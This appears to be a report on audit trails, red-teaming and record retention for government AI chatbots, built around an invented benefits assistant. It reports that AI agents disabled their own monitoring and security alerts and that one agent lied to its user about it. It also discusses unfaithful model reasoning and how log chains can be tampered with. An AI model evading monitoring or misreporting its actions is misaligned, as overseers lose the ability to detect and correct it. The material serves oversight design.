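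MyCity is a clearer case of withdrawal, though it took about two years. In 2024 journalists found the chatbot telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions. In December 2025 the auditors recommended red-teaming. The technology office replied that it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor called it "functionally unusable" and presented the closure as a way to save money. The journalists' tests contributed to the decision, because a member of his transition team had read about them and suggested closing the chatbot.

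Alaska's court system acted on its own test results before launching its chatbot. The project was planned for three months but took more than 15, and the team gave up its aim of matching the help that human staff provide. The chatbot launched in January 2026 with a smaller role.

Other cancellations offer little evidence about testing. Quebec dropped a planned government chatbot before writing its feasibility study because the project "was not prioritized", CTV News reported in *Quebec scraps AI and automation projects in the public sector*.

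### One finding from discovery to decision

Suppose the red team tests the benefits assistant's lookup tool 200 times on the copy, and the assistant reveals another invented person's claim status in three conversations. The logs show that the tool returned the wrong record in 14 attempts, but in the other 11 the model or the output filter happened to leave it out. The planned failure criterion covers anything the tool returns, so the failure rate is 7%, although users would have seen the wrong record in only 1.5% of attempts.

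Even 1.5% is far too high. If one in ten of the 40,000 daily conversations involves a claim lookup, that rate would mean 60 disclosures a day. The testers deliberately used claimants with matching surnames and dates of birth, so the real rate should be much lower. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the assistant would disclose about 220 people's claim status a year. And at 1.5% per independent try, a former partner would have an even chance of succeeding within 46 tries. The finding keeps the severity score of 6 that the team gave it during planning.

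The developers propose adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant never to discuss anyone else's claim. This takes ten minutes, and a rerun of 200 attempts might show no disclosures. But the 95% upper limit on the disclosure rate would still be about 1.5%, also the earlier figure, so the result would be weak evidence of improvement. The instruction also doesn't fix the cause, which is that the tool gives the model the wrong record as if it were the user's own. The model may have no way to detect the error.

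The department switches the lookup off that day and redesigns it. Claimants will have to sign in, and the code will take the claim number from the account instead of the conversation. The model can then receive only that account's record, whatever someone types. Asking for a claim number in the chat would have been quicker and prevented most accidental matches, but a former partner might have the number on an old letter.

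For the retest, a program signs in as each of 50 invented claimants and requests the claims of the other 49. The tool refuses all 2,450 requests. The testers then repeat the original 200 conversations and add 200 new ones. They find that if a claimant forgets to sign out of a library computer, the next user can see her claim, and that a daughter with legal authority to act for her father can't see his. The developers add an automatic sign-out, and the department directs authorised relatives to its telephone line.

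The head of housing support approves an April launch without the lookup, then signs a second decision in June to turn it on. She accepts the remaining risk that someone will use a stolen password, and makes her approval conditional on the sign-in check. If a colleague later wants the tool to search by surname again, to help people without accounts, he needs a new decision from her.

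## What the audit trail should record and how to protect it

Suppose a claimant complains in September that the benefits assistant gave her the wrong earnings limit in June. To check, the department needs a record of the conversation and of the decisions behind the system she used.

An audit trail has two layers, use records and decision records. The use records cover what happens in each conversation, and software writes hundreds of thousands of them a day. The decision records cover tests, approvals, waivers, changes and incidents, and officials may add only a few a week. Both layers should use the same version and decision numbers, so that an investigator can trace a bad reply to the approval that covered it.

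### Use records

Each field in a use record should answer a question that someone will probably ask later.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | Which rules and guidance were in force when the claimant asked? |
| User or service identity | Whose conversation was it, and which copy of the assistant handled it? |
| Prompt, with conversation and turn numbers | What did the claimant ask, and what had she already explained? |
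| Instructions | Which version of the system prompt did the model receive? |
| Retrieved documents | Which passages did the search program supply, and from which version of each page? |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how much randomness did the settings allow? |
| Output | What did the model write, and what did the claimant see? |
| Filter actions | Did a filter block or change anything, and under which rule? |
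| Tool calls | What did the assistant look up or do, and what came back? |
| Human edits and overrides | Did anyone correct or reject the output, and why? |

The model version is easy to record wrongly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, has separate fields for the model an application requests and the model that generates the response. In its examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". A department that logs only the requested name may not notice when the supplier switches to a newer version.

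The same convention makes recording the prompt, system instructions and reply opt-in, and warns that prompts and replies are likely to contain personal data. This default is sensible for most software, but a developer who installs the logging without changing it will record model names, settings and message lengths, but not the text of the prompts, instructions or replies.

The output field needs both the unfiltered and the filtered version. In the red team's test of the lookup tool, most of the wrong records never reached the user and appeared only in the tool's log.

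Human edits matter most where staff use the model's drafts. If a caseworker changes a draft letter, the trail should keep both versions, because a box marked "reviewed" doesn't show what she changed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It recommends also recording when authority passes between person and system, when someone corrects a misunderstanding, and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and the case of Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. These two examples don't show that the extra fields help investigators, but recording who made the final decision takes almost no effort.

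### Decision records

| Event | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Configuration, date, attempts, failures, where the full results are | What did the department know before launch? |
| Approval | Official, scope, conditions, expiry date | Who accepted the risk, and for what use? |
| Waiver | Requirement waived, reason, official, end date | Which safeguard was missing, and who agreed to that? |
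| Model or system change | Old and new versions, who made the change, on what authority and why | What was different the next day? |
| Incident | When someone noticed, who assessed it, the evidence, the action taken | When did the department find out, and what did it do? |

Canada's version of this list includes the legal basis for a decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about systems that make or support administrative decisions, treats audit trails as a matter of procedural fairness. The government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the trail will show which version of the system was used for each decision, who the authorised decision-maker is, and the chain of legislative authority. For the benefits assistant, the department could record the relevant regulation once for each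 guidance page, so that an investigator could trace a reply to the page and then to the law.

### The framework of Ojewale and colleagues

The framework Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 is the most complete design here for combining the two layers. Its three parts capture events, store them and let auditors use them.

Emitters capture most of the events in the audit trail. An emitter is a small piece of code attached to a tool the team already uses, and it writes a structured event whenever something happens in that tool. For example, when an engineer changes the assistant's settings, the emitter attached to the program that manages them writes a ServingConfigChanged event. Other emitters record training runs, evaluations, deployments, requests to the model, filter actions and incidents.

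People write the records of governance events because a program cannot observe an official's reasons. An event can be an approval, a risk waiver or an attestation (a formal statement about, for example, a dataset's licence). Each record includes the owner, the reason, the models or deployments the event applies to, and links to supporting documents.

All events share the same core metadata:

- an event number, a timestamp and the event type
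- the system and the actor, which may be a person or a program
- identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment
- a details field for anything specific to that type of event
- two codes that link the event to the one before it, and an optional signature

Sectors can add their own rules in what the paper calls profiles. For example, a profile can require approval before any deployment is completed. The department could build that rule into its deployment software, which would then keep the claim lookup off until the head of housing support had signed the approval.

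The events go into an append-only store, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones. A reviewer can use the auditor interface to check that the entries are intact, put everything about one deployment in order, compare two releases, and export the relevant part as evidence. The system can also log each export to record who looked at what.

Under the framework, suppliers that won't share their raw logs can also publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The department can then confirm that the entry exists and that nobody has altered it, without seeing the rest.

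#### What the software was tested on

The proof of concept is an open-source Python library that connects to a common set of training tools and a common type of web service. Officials can enter approvals by typing a command. The team ran the library on example components, including a training script for a demonstration model, and published the short resulting log.

The paper reports no trial in a working organisation, no measurements under heavy traffic, no study with auditors and no test in which an attacker tried to forge entries. Its claim that the software adds little work rests on how little code a developer has to write, which is decent evidence about installing the software but not about running it at high volume. The benefits assistant would write about 117 million use records a year, and the paper lists scale as an unsolved problem.

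The library's way of recording conversations would also be a problem for a public service, because it stores a hash of each request and reply, with only an optional short preview of the text. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. If the claimant had saved an exact copy of the reply, the department could check it against the hash, but it couldn't recover the reply from the hash alone. The framework lets such entries point to fuller logs with stricter access, and the benefits assistant would need those logs.

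### Comparing the official lists

Australia's Criterion 9 and the EU's Article 12 are much less specific than the research design. Their legal force differs too, but the table compares only the contents of the record.

| Record | Ojewale and colleagues | Australia, *Statement 4* | EU, Article 12 | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Metadata and hashes, with links to fuller logs | Agencies may turn capture on or off | Not specified for most systems | All recommendations and decisions |
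| Version in use | Yes | Suggested | Not specified | Yes, for each decision |
| Who made a change, and why | Yes | Suggested, with the authority for it | Not specified | A log of changes |
| Approvals and waivers | Yes | Only the authority for changes | Not specified | The authorised decision-maker |
| Human overrides | Links from outputs to later decisions | Not listed | Not specified for most systems | Yes |
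| Protection against alteration | Yes | Not listed | Not specified | Not listed |

*Statement 4* is more thorough about changes to the system, and the Canadian questions about individual decisions. A department could simply combine the two.

The EU sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the start and end of each use, the database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These items are easy to adapt to the benefits assistant, whose log would record the start and end of each conversation, the version of the document store, the message that triggered a claim lookup, and the name of any official who checked the answer.

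More detailed standards for AI logging are being developed. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026 and that a related European one was out for comment. An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covered logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). A department building an audit trail now should give each field a plain, distinct name so that it can match the fields to the final standard later.

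### A log that counted tokens but kept no text

British Columbia's shared AI platform for government ministries is an early-stage pilot, according to BC Government's *AI Services Hub*. A February 2026 gap analysis in the project's public code repository found that the platform's usage log for OpenAI models recorded the model name, the team using it and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The log did not include the prompts or replies, so someone investigating a complaint could have found out how much text a ministry had sent and received, but not what it said.

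The gap probably reflects the purpose of usage monitoring, which BC Government's *Cost Tracking* describes as dividing the platform's costs among the ministries. Token counts are enough for that. The platform runs on Microsoft's cloud, where the default logging had a similar gap in 2024. It did not record prompts and replies, so Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* offered an additional gateway that did.

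The repository's proposed fix would store the prompt, the reply, the safety filter's result, the model and the time. Each team could choose whether to turn it on, so a team that left it off would still have no record of its conversations. The platform would also remove personal information before logging, which protects privacy but could delete the surname that made a lookup tool return the wrong claim.

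By June 2026, BC Government's *Architecture Decision Records* listed 19 decisions, including ones on usage monitoring and the removal of personal information, but none on audit logging. The proposal still listed confirming the audit requirements as a task, so this gap doesn't mean that the province broke a rule. British Columbia deserves some credit for doing this work in public, since other governments may well have the same gap in systems that outsiders can't inspect.

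Even a log that keeps text may not keep all of it. An earlier version of Microsoft's gateway logged at most 8,192 characters of each prompt and reply. A prompt with 20,000 characters of retrieved guidance would have lost more than half its text, possibly including the page that caused an error. Whoever sets up a log should test it with a very long message and check that it records the end.

### One record from the benefits assistant

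The record below covers one turn in June, after the head of housing support had switched on the claim lookup for signed-in users. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | Number 184,113; type: reply sent |
| Time | 22 June 2027, 10:14:07, UTC+1 |
| Service | Benefits assistant, live version 2.3 |
| User | Account code U-7F31, signed in |
| Conversation | C-58213, turn 3 |
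| Prompt | "I start a second job on Monday. How much can I earn before my housing support changes, and is my claim still open?" |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 31 |
| Retrieved documents | Page 112, "Earnings limits", version 6, passage 2 |
| Model | Requested: "standard-latest"; answered: "standard-2027-05-18" |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2 (low randomness); limit of 600 tokens; no seed |
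| Tool call | Claim lookup, permissions version 4; claim number taken from the account; result: claim HS-20481, open |
| Output before filters | "You can earn up to 210 a week. Your claim HS-20481 is open." |
| Filter actions | Input filter, version 9: none. Output filter, version 12: removed the claim number |
| Reply shown | "You can earn up to 210 a week. Your claim is open." |
| Human edit or override | None; no member of staff saw the reply before the claimant did |
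| Approval in force | Decision 47, head of housing support, 8 June 2027 |
| Links | Hash of the previous entry, hash of this entry, signature of the logging service |

If the correct limit in June was 230 a week, an investigator would first check version 6 of page 112. If it gives 210, the model repeated an out-of-date page correctly, and the department needs to find out why the search program still had it. If it gives 230, the model got the number wrong. These faults need different repairs, and the department couldn't tell them apart without the page version.

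Some entries refer to longer records. Decision 47 refers to the red team's results and the conditions of the approval. The number 31 refers to the full text of the system prompt, which the department stores once instead of copying into every turn.

### How much storage the trail needs

A turn takes about 4 KB if the record holds the message, the reply and the short fields. At 320,000 turns a day, the trail grows by 1.28 GB a day, or about 470 GB a year. Storing the retrieved guidance as well might add 20 KB to each turn, which would raise the growth to 7.7 GB a day, or about 2.8 TB a year.

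One ordinary hard disk can hold 2.8 TB, so disk space is a poor reason for leaving out the text. Searching, backing up and protecting the records will cost more than the disk. Commercial monitoring services may also charge by volume, and logging full prompts would raise those charges significantly, according to the British Columbia proposal.

The department can save most of the space by storing each version of a guidance page once and recording only the version number and which passages were used in each turn. Five such references might take 0.5 KB, which brings a turn to 4.5 KB and the yearly total to about 530 GB. If the store has 3,000 pages of 20 KB each, a complete copy is 60 MB, and a new copy every week would add just over 3 GB a year. The old pages then become part of the audit trail, so if an editor deletes version 6 of page 112, thousands of records will refer to a page that no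 longer exists.

Logging the model's full input at every turn can also waste space, because that input usually includes the whole conversation so far. The first message of an eight-turn conversation would be stored eight times. If each turn adds 2 KB of text, the log takes up 72 KB per conversation instead of 16 KB, or an extra 2.24 GB a day. It is better to store each message once, in order, and record which earlier messages the model received at each turn.

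Another way to save space is to log only a sample of conversations, which the British Columbia proposal also suggested considering. A sample is fine for estimating how often the assistant gives bad answers, but it is useless for most complaints, because a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing the claimant's conversation.

### Protecting the trail from changes

An intruder may want to delete the evidence of an attack, an official may want to hide a mistake, and an engineer clearing out old files could do as much damage by accident. The department needs several protections because no single one covers every risk.

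#### Append-only storage

The department should start with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. If an entry is wrong, someone adds a correction that refers to it, and both remain. However, an administrator can usually change the storage settings, and could turn off the append-only rule, edit the trail and turn the rule back on.

#### Hash chaining

Hash chaining makes many of those edits visible. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 64-character code. The first entry has no previous hash, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

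In a simplified version, the starting hash is 100. To get each new hash, the system multiplies the previous one by 7, adds a number that represents the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Contents | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official signs decision 47 | 7 × 100 + 47 = 747 | 747 |
| 2 | Assistant gives a limit of 210 | 7 × 747 + 210 = 5,439 | 439 |
| 3 | Editor replaces page 112 | 7 × 439 + 112 = 3,185 | 185 |

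Suppose someone wants to hide the wrong answer and changes 210 to 230 in entry 2. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 5,459, so the hash should be 459, but the entry still has 439. If they correct that hash too, entry 3's hash is now wrong, because 7 × 459 + 112 is 3,325 and the hash should be 325.

The culprit can fix that too by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which gives a chain of 747, 459 and 325 with no errors. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can compute it without a secret key. It only stops him from finding a different entry with the same hash, which would be easy in the toy version.

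#### Copies of the latest hash

To catch a complete recalculation, someone outside the department's control has to hold a copy of the latest hash. An auditor who wrote down 185 at the end of the day will see that 325 is wrong. The table gives the result for each kind of interference.

| What happens | Chain afterwards | Chain alone | Chain with an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes entry 2 only | 747, 439, 185 | Detects it | Detects it |
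| Someone changes entry 2 and recalculates the rest | 747, 459, 325 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Someone deletes entry 2 only | 747, 185 | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone deletes entry 3, the latest | 747, 439 | Misses it | Detects it |
| The assistant never writes entry 2 | 747, 341 | Misses it | Misses it |
| The assistant writes a false figure in entry 2 | Consistent | Misses it | Misses it |

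Ojewale and colleagues overstate the protection that their library's basic chain gives when they write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Their wider design is safer because it allows signatures and the registration of hashes with an outside timestamping service.

Outside copies protect only the entries that existed at the time of copying. With hourly copies, a culprit could rewrite up to an hour of records, which is about 13,000 turns on average. Copying every minute reduces that to about 220 turns. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so copies every minute would use less than 50 KB a day, which leaves little reason to copy less often.

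The national audit office, the archives or another department could hold the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the logs of AI agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. That might suit organisations with no third party they all trust. A department can probably get the same protection by sending the hash to an auditor who returns a dated receipt.

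#### Signatures

A hash shows that an entry has changed, but anyone can compute one. A digital signature also shows whose key signed the entry. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The logging service should sign records of use, and officials should sign approvals with their own keys, so that an administrator can't forge an approval from the head of housing support.

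The signing key must not be stored on the same server as the assistant, or an intruder who takes over the server can sign false entries. Some systems also replace the key at short intervals and destroy the old one, so an intruder who steals the key can forge current entries but not earlier ones. Bellare and Yee described this idea, called forward integrity, in 1997.

#### Separation of duties

The department should divide the work so that nobody can both cause a problem and erase the record of it. The team that runs the assistant can add entries but can't administer the store. The store's administrators can't approve changes to the assistant. A third group, perhaps internal audit, checks the chain against the outside copies. A small department without enough people for this could ask a central government service to run the store.

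A system must not be able to change its own log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled automatic alerts to the security team and another had removed a monitoring integration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The safest arrangement for the benefits assistant is to require all messages, model calls and tool calls to pass through a separate gateway. The gateway writes the audit entries, and the assistant has no password for the store that holds them.

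#### Events that nobody wrote down

Missing entries need a different check, because no calculation on the trail can reveal an event that was never recorded. The department can compare the trail with counts from other sources. If the web server sent 320,000 replies yesterday and the trail has 318,400, 1,600 are missing. The supplier's bill gives another count, so token totals like British Columbia's are useful here. Testers can also send marked messages through the live service and check that every one appears in the trail.

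The gateway could write each log entry before it releases the reply, and withhold the reply if the write fails. Every reply that reached a claimant would then be recorded, but a fault in the log would stop the whole service. A reasonable compromise for the benefits assistant is to switch off the claim lookup until the log works again, but keep answering general questions for a short time and store those records on a separate disk.

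#### Keeping text outside the chain

Retention and privacy rules may require the department to delete a conversation, but if the chain contains the text, deleting it breaks the chain. The department can instead store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. When it deletes the text, the chain stays intact and still shows that a message existed.

A hash computed from short text alone can reveal that text. If a field holds only a surname, an outsider could hash every common surname and look for a match. The program should add a long random value to the text before computing the hash, keep that value with the text, and delete both together.

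### Why replaying a prompt may not reproduce the answer

An investigator with a full record who resends the claimant's question may still get a different reply, as testers can when they repeat an attack. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the supplier's computers process requests can change the wording. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The supplier may also have retired the model since June.

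The audit trail must keep the original reply. A department that stored only the inputs and planned to regenerate the output later would have no evidence of what the claimant read.

Replaying is still useful for estimating how often a fault occurs. Suppose the investigator finds that page 112 was correct, restores the June configuration and asks the question 200 times. If the assistant gives the wrong limit 30 times, the fault is common and has probably affected other claimants. If it never does, the June record is still evidence that the error happened, and the fault may be rare or may depend on something the test didn't restore. The investigator should give the model the stored result of the claim lookup instead of running it again, because the claim may have closed since.

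### What a model's written reasoning is worth as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and some suppliers provide it, sometimes only as a summary. This reasoning can look like the most valuable part of the trail. For example, if the reasoning for the June reply mentions "the limit on page 112", it seems to show the investigator what caused the reply.

However, the reasoning is also model output and may leave out what determined the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, and current ones may explain their answers better, but the result shows that a plausible explanation can be wrong about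 why a model gave its answer.

Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading of this kind would make the reasoning less informative. A department buying a model can't easily tell how much of this grading the model has had.

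An agent's later account of its actions can also be false. According to ABC News, the OpenAI agent that removed the monitoring integration told its user that it hadn't. The gateway's record of tool calls is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent claims.

The department should keep the model's reasoning when available, in a separate field, and use it to form testable hypotheses. If the reasoning for the June reply mentions page 112, the investigator can remove that page from a copy of the system and repeat the question. If the new answer no longer gives the wrong limit, that is much stronger evidence about the cause than anything the model wrote.

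## How long to keep the trail and who may see it

The claimant who got the wrong earnings limit in June needs the department to have kept her conversation. But the same store holds everyone else's conversations, and people tell a benefits service about illnesses, debts and violent partners. If the benefits assistant keeps full text for 18 months, the store will hold about 22 million conversations that an intruder could steal, and each extra month will add 1.2 million.

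When caseworkers draft letters with a model, the trail also records what each of them asked, when, and how much of the draft they changed. An investigator can use those entries to find out how a wrong letter went out, but a manager could also use them to rank caseworkers by speed. American Oversight (2025), a US watchdog group, asked several agencies in April 2025 for records about the reported use of AI to monitor government employees' communications. The requests don't establish that the monitoring took place, but a complete log of staff prompts would make such monitoring easy. Staff who expect to be watched may also switch to private accounts, leaving the department with no record of what they asked.

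The applicable laws can conflict because they use different tests. The test under US records law is what an agency did with the information. Under data protection law it is whether the department still needs the information, and under freedom-of-information law it is whether the department holds it.

### The US National Archives memo

NARA said in its memo of August 21, 2026 that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Each agency has to look at what happened to the material afterwards. The material is more likely to be a record if someone relied on it in a decision, used it in official business, shared it with colleagues or put it into an agency system. The agency also has to consider whether it controls the material and has another legal or business need to keep it.

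NARA illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, an employee exploring topics for a white paper asks an AI platform a question and turns on its audit trail in case she wants to return to the answer. Then she changes the focus of the assignment. She never saves the exchange in an agency system, shows it to a colleague or uses it in her research, so NARA considers it probably not a record. It resembles rough notes kept for convenience, and the agency can delete it without an approved schedule.

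In the other scenario, the misuse investigation described earlier, an agency extracts one employee's log from the trail it keeps on everyone. The agency's filing rules place such extracts in the investigative case file, so the agency must keep the extract for as long as it keeps that file. The rest of the trail may still not be a record.

NARA's memo exempts the software itself, but a prompt that an official types into ChatGPT can be a record if she saves it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* could mislead a department on this point, because it reports that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records.

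#### Transitory, testing and audit records

Two items in NARA's approved schedules allow agencies to destroy certain records quickly. One covers transitory records, which an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for any legal or financial obligation. The agency can destroy these when it no longer needs them. The other covers intermediary records, which are used to create a later record. The agency can destroy these as soon as the later record exists.

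The rule on intermediary records could let agencies delete useful evidence. Suppose a caseworker asks a model to draft a refusal letter, corrects two paragraphs and sends it. If the agency classes her prompt and the draft as intermediary, it can delete both the same day, and nobody will be able to tell which parts of the refusal she wrote. An agency that wants this evidence for appeals should require in its own schedule that both be kept.

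NARA puts records of designing, developing and testing AI systems under item 011 of General Records Schedule 3.1. Records of auditing and evaluation come under item 040 of the same schedule, and system access logs under items 030 and 031 of Schedule 3.2. The memo gives only the item numbers, so a records officer has to look up the retention periods. A red-team report could count as either testing or evaluation, and the agency should choose one before the exercise starts. The general schedules do not yet cover senior-level AI policies or data kept only for training AI, so agencies have to propose their own schedules for those.

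The NARA memo doesn't fit a public chatbot well, because the five common uses it describes (research, summarising, drafting, meeting notes and editing) are mostly desk work by staff. The benefits assistant's conversations still meet most of NARA's criteria, since the agency controls them, keeps them in its own system and uses them for official business. A claimant may need her conversation for an appeal, so a US agency would be unwise to class it as transitory.

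### The objection that agencies can avoid oversight

In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published on the legal site Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object that agencies can shield their decisions from oversight by failing to create records of their AI use.

Suppose an official asks a commercial chatbot whether to close a programme, finds the answer persuasive, and recommends closure in her own words without saving the exchange. Under NARA's criteria, her reliance on the answer favours treating it as a record. But NARA states that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a service such as ChatGPT passively retains, unless someone downloads or captures it and uses it officially. The prompts on NARA's list of likely records are ones saved in an agency system. The official can therefore influence whether a record exists by not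 saving the exchange. In a social media post, Marcum (2026) also read the memo as covering prompts only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and added that there seemed to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy.

NARA reasons that the law has never treated everything an agency makes or receives as a record, and that uncirculated rough notes usually aren't worth preserving. The number of users also supports NARA's position, though the memo doesn't make this argument. Federal AI deals had more than 3.4 million users across government in May, an official said in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each sent ten prompts a day, agencies would have more than 34 million prompts to classify daily. NARA also reminds agencies that they must adequately document their decisions, and that material can be worth preserving even if no existing policy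 covers it.

A chatbot's answer is less like a rough note than it seems, because it is advice from an outside company's product and software can easily copy the text. NARA has been more practical about messaging apps. Its *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025) pointed agencies to automated tools that capture every message on services such as Signal and WhatsApp, whereas the AI memo leaves agencies to decide whether to log everything.

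NARA doesn't explain who would notice a wrong decision about what counts as a record. Each agency decides for itself, and outsiders can't challenge the classification of an exchange that nobody kept. The critics' objection doesn't settle how much to keep. Storing every prompt indefinitely would prevent the evasion but create the surveillance and security risks described above. A sensible compromise is to capture all prompts on official accounts automatically, delete most of them after a few months, and require officials to add to the decision file any AI answer that influenced the decision.

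As written, the rule for the White House is broader. In a letter to President Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) argued that prompts he or his advisers submit in their official duties, and the replies, belong to the United States and must be preserved. The definition of presidential records they cite covers material "created or received" in the course of official activities, without NARA's additional test of whether it is worth preserving. They were responding to reports that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, shortly before he ordered it. No evidence shows that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). A preserved transcript would show what advice he got.

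### The EU's minimum period and data protection limits

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs from high-risk systems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not keep data that identifies people for longer than its purposes require. The GDPR does not specify a number of months, so the department has to choose a period and be able to justify it, including for entries that identify its staff.

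Six months is too short for many benefit disputes. A woman who was given the wrong earnings limit in June may find out only at her annual review the following spring, when the department asks her to repay money. If the department had deleted its records at the six-month minimum, it would have complied with the Act but destroyed her evidence in December. But the possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every conversation for ten years.

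A department could set the retention period by measuring the time between the advice and the complaint in several hundred past cases, then choosing a period that covers nearly all of them. Conversations that people complain about then move into a case file with its own retention period, so the few long disputes don't determine how long the department keeps the other 40,000 conversations from the same day.

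### Officials' prompts and freedom of information

UK freedom-of-information law covers more prompts than NARA's memo does. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, May 2026 guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, states that if staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the results are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. A UK request could probably cover the white-paper employee's abandoned question for as long as the tool stored it. Inaccurate AI output isn't exempt, but the authority should explain any doubts about its accuracy.

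The best-known release came before that guidance. In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the whole ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state. The department refused, explaining in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the account mixed personal and official prompts, and that separating the two in the data export would exceed the cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested asking for a plain-text copy of the official exchanges only.

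That narrower request succeeded on 11 March. According to DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter to someone with no scientific background. The content was harmless, but the release showed that a minister's prompts can be public information. The text has no model versions or dates, so a reader can't tell whether he asked about small businesses before or after a related policy decision.

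Later requesters had less success. One asked for the prompts of four other ministers in the department, and DSIT (2025) refused, saying that complying would be a "grossly oppressive burden" because exempt material was scattered through a large volume of data. Its advice included narrowing the request to emails with a particular subject line, which suggests that the search had covered correspondence as well as chatbot histories. On the same day, the department answered a similar request about all its ministers by classing the information as accessible by other means. Separate official accounts with a simple export function would have made these requests much easier to answer.

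A freedom-of-information request can't recover information that was never recorded. The Home Office told someone who asked about its use of ChatGPT that it held no information, and in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) the regulator accepted this on the balance of probabilities. Authorities may also resist releasing information they do hold. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in research tax relief, asked the UK tax authority, HMRC, about its use of LLMs in checking claims. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it to protect tax collection, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). The tribunal ruled in his favour and ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held the information. His case was about how an authority uses AI, so it doesn't settle when officials must release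 individual prompts.

Some local rules in the United States are broader than NARA's. King County, in Washington State, treats prompts and results as public records whenever the use relates to county business, and bases the retention period on their content and function. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that prompts are also subject to retention schedules in North Carolina, but that confidentiality laws still protect material such as social services records. A public-records rule therefore doesn't have to open claimants' conversations to anyone who asks.

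An agency may also be unable to search records that a supplier holds. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center raised this problem in EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024). The gateway recommended for the benefits assistant avoids it because the department keeps its own copy of the records.

### Reducing what the trail exposes

#### Redaction before storage

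People may type details the department never needs, such as card numbers and passwords. A program should delete these before they reach the trail. An investigator may need names, however, to trace a lookup fault. The program can replace each name with a label such as PERSON-1 and keep the real names in a separate store with tighter access. An investigator can then restore the names for one complaint, while everyone else works with the labels.

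No redaction program catches everything. If 5% of the assistant's 320,000 daily turns contain a name and the program finds 98% of them, about 320 turns a day will still contain a name after redaction. People can also be identified without a name, such as the only midwife in a village. The department should therefore protect the redacted text as personal data.

#### Separate keys for content and metadata

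The department should encrypt conversation text and metadata, such as times, model versions and filter actions, with different keys. An engineer can then check whether errors rose after a model update without reading anyone's messages. Metadata still needs protection, since the fact that a particular account asked about emergency housing at 3 a.m. is revealing by itself.

Giving each conversation its own content key also makes deletion more reliable. When the department destroys the key, every copy of that conversation becomes unreadable, including any on a forgotten backup. At 32 bytes each, 40,000 keys a day take up about 1.3 MB. A single key for each month would be simpler, but the department couldn't destroy it without losing any conversation from that month that it still needed for an appeal.

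#### Logged access to the log

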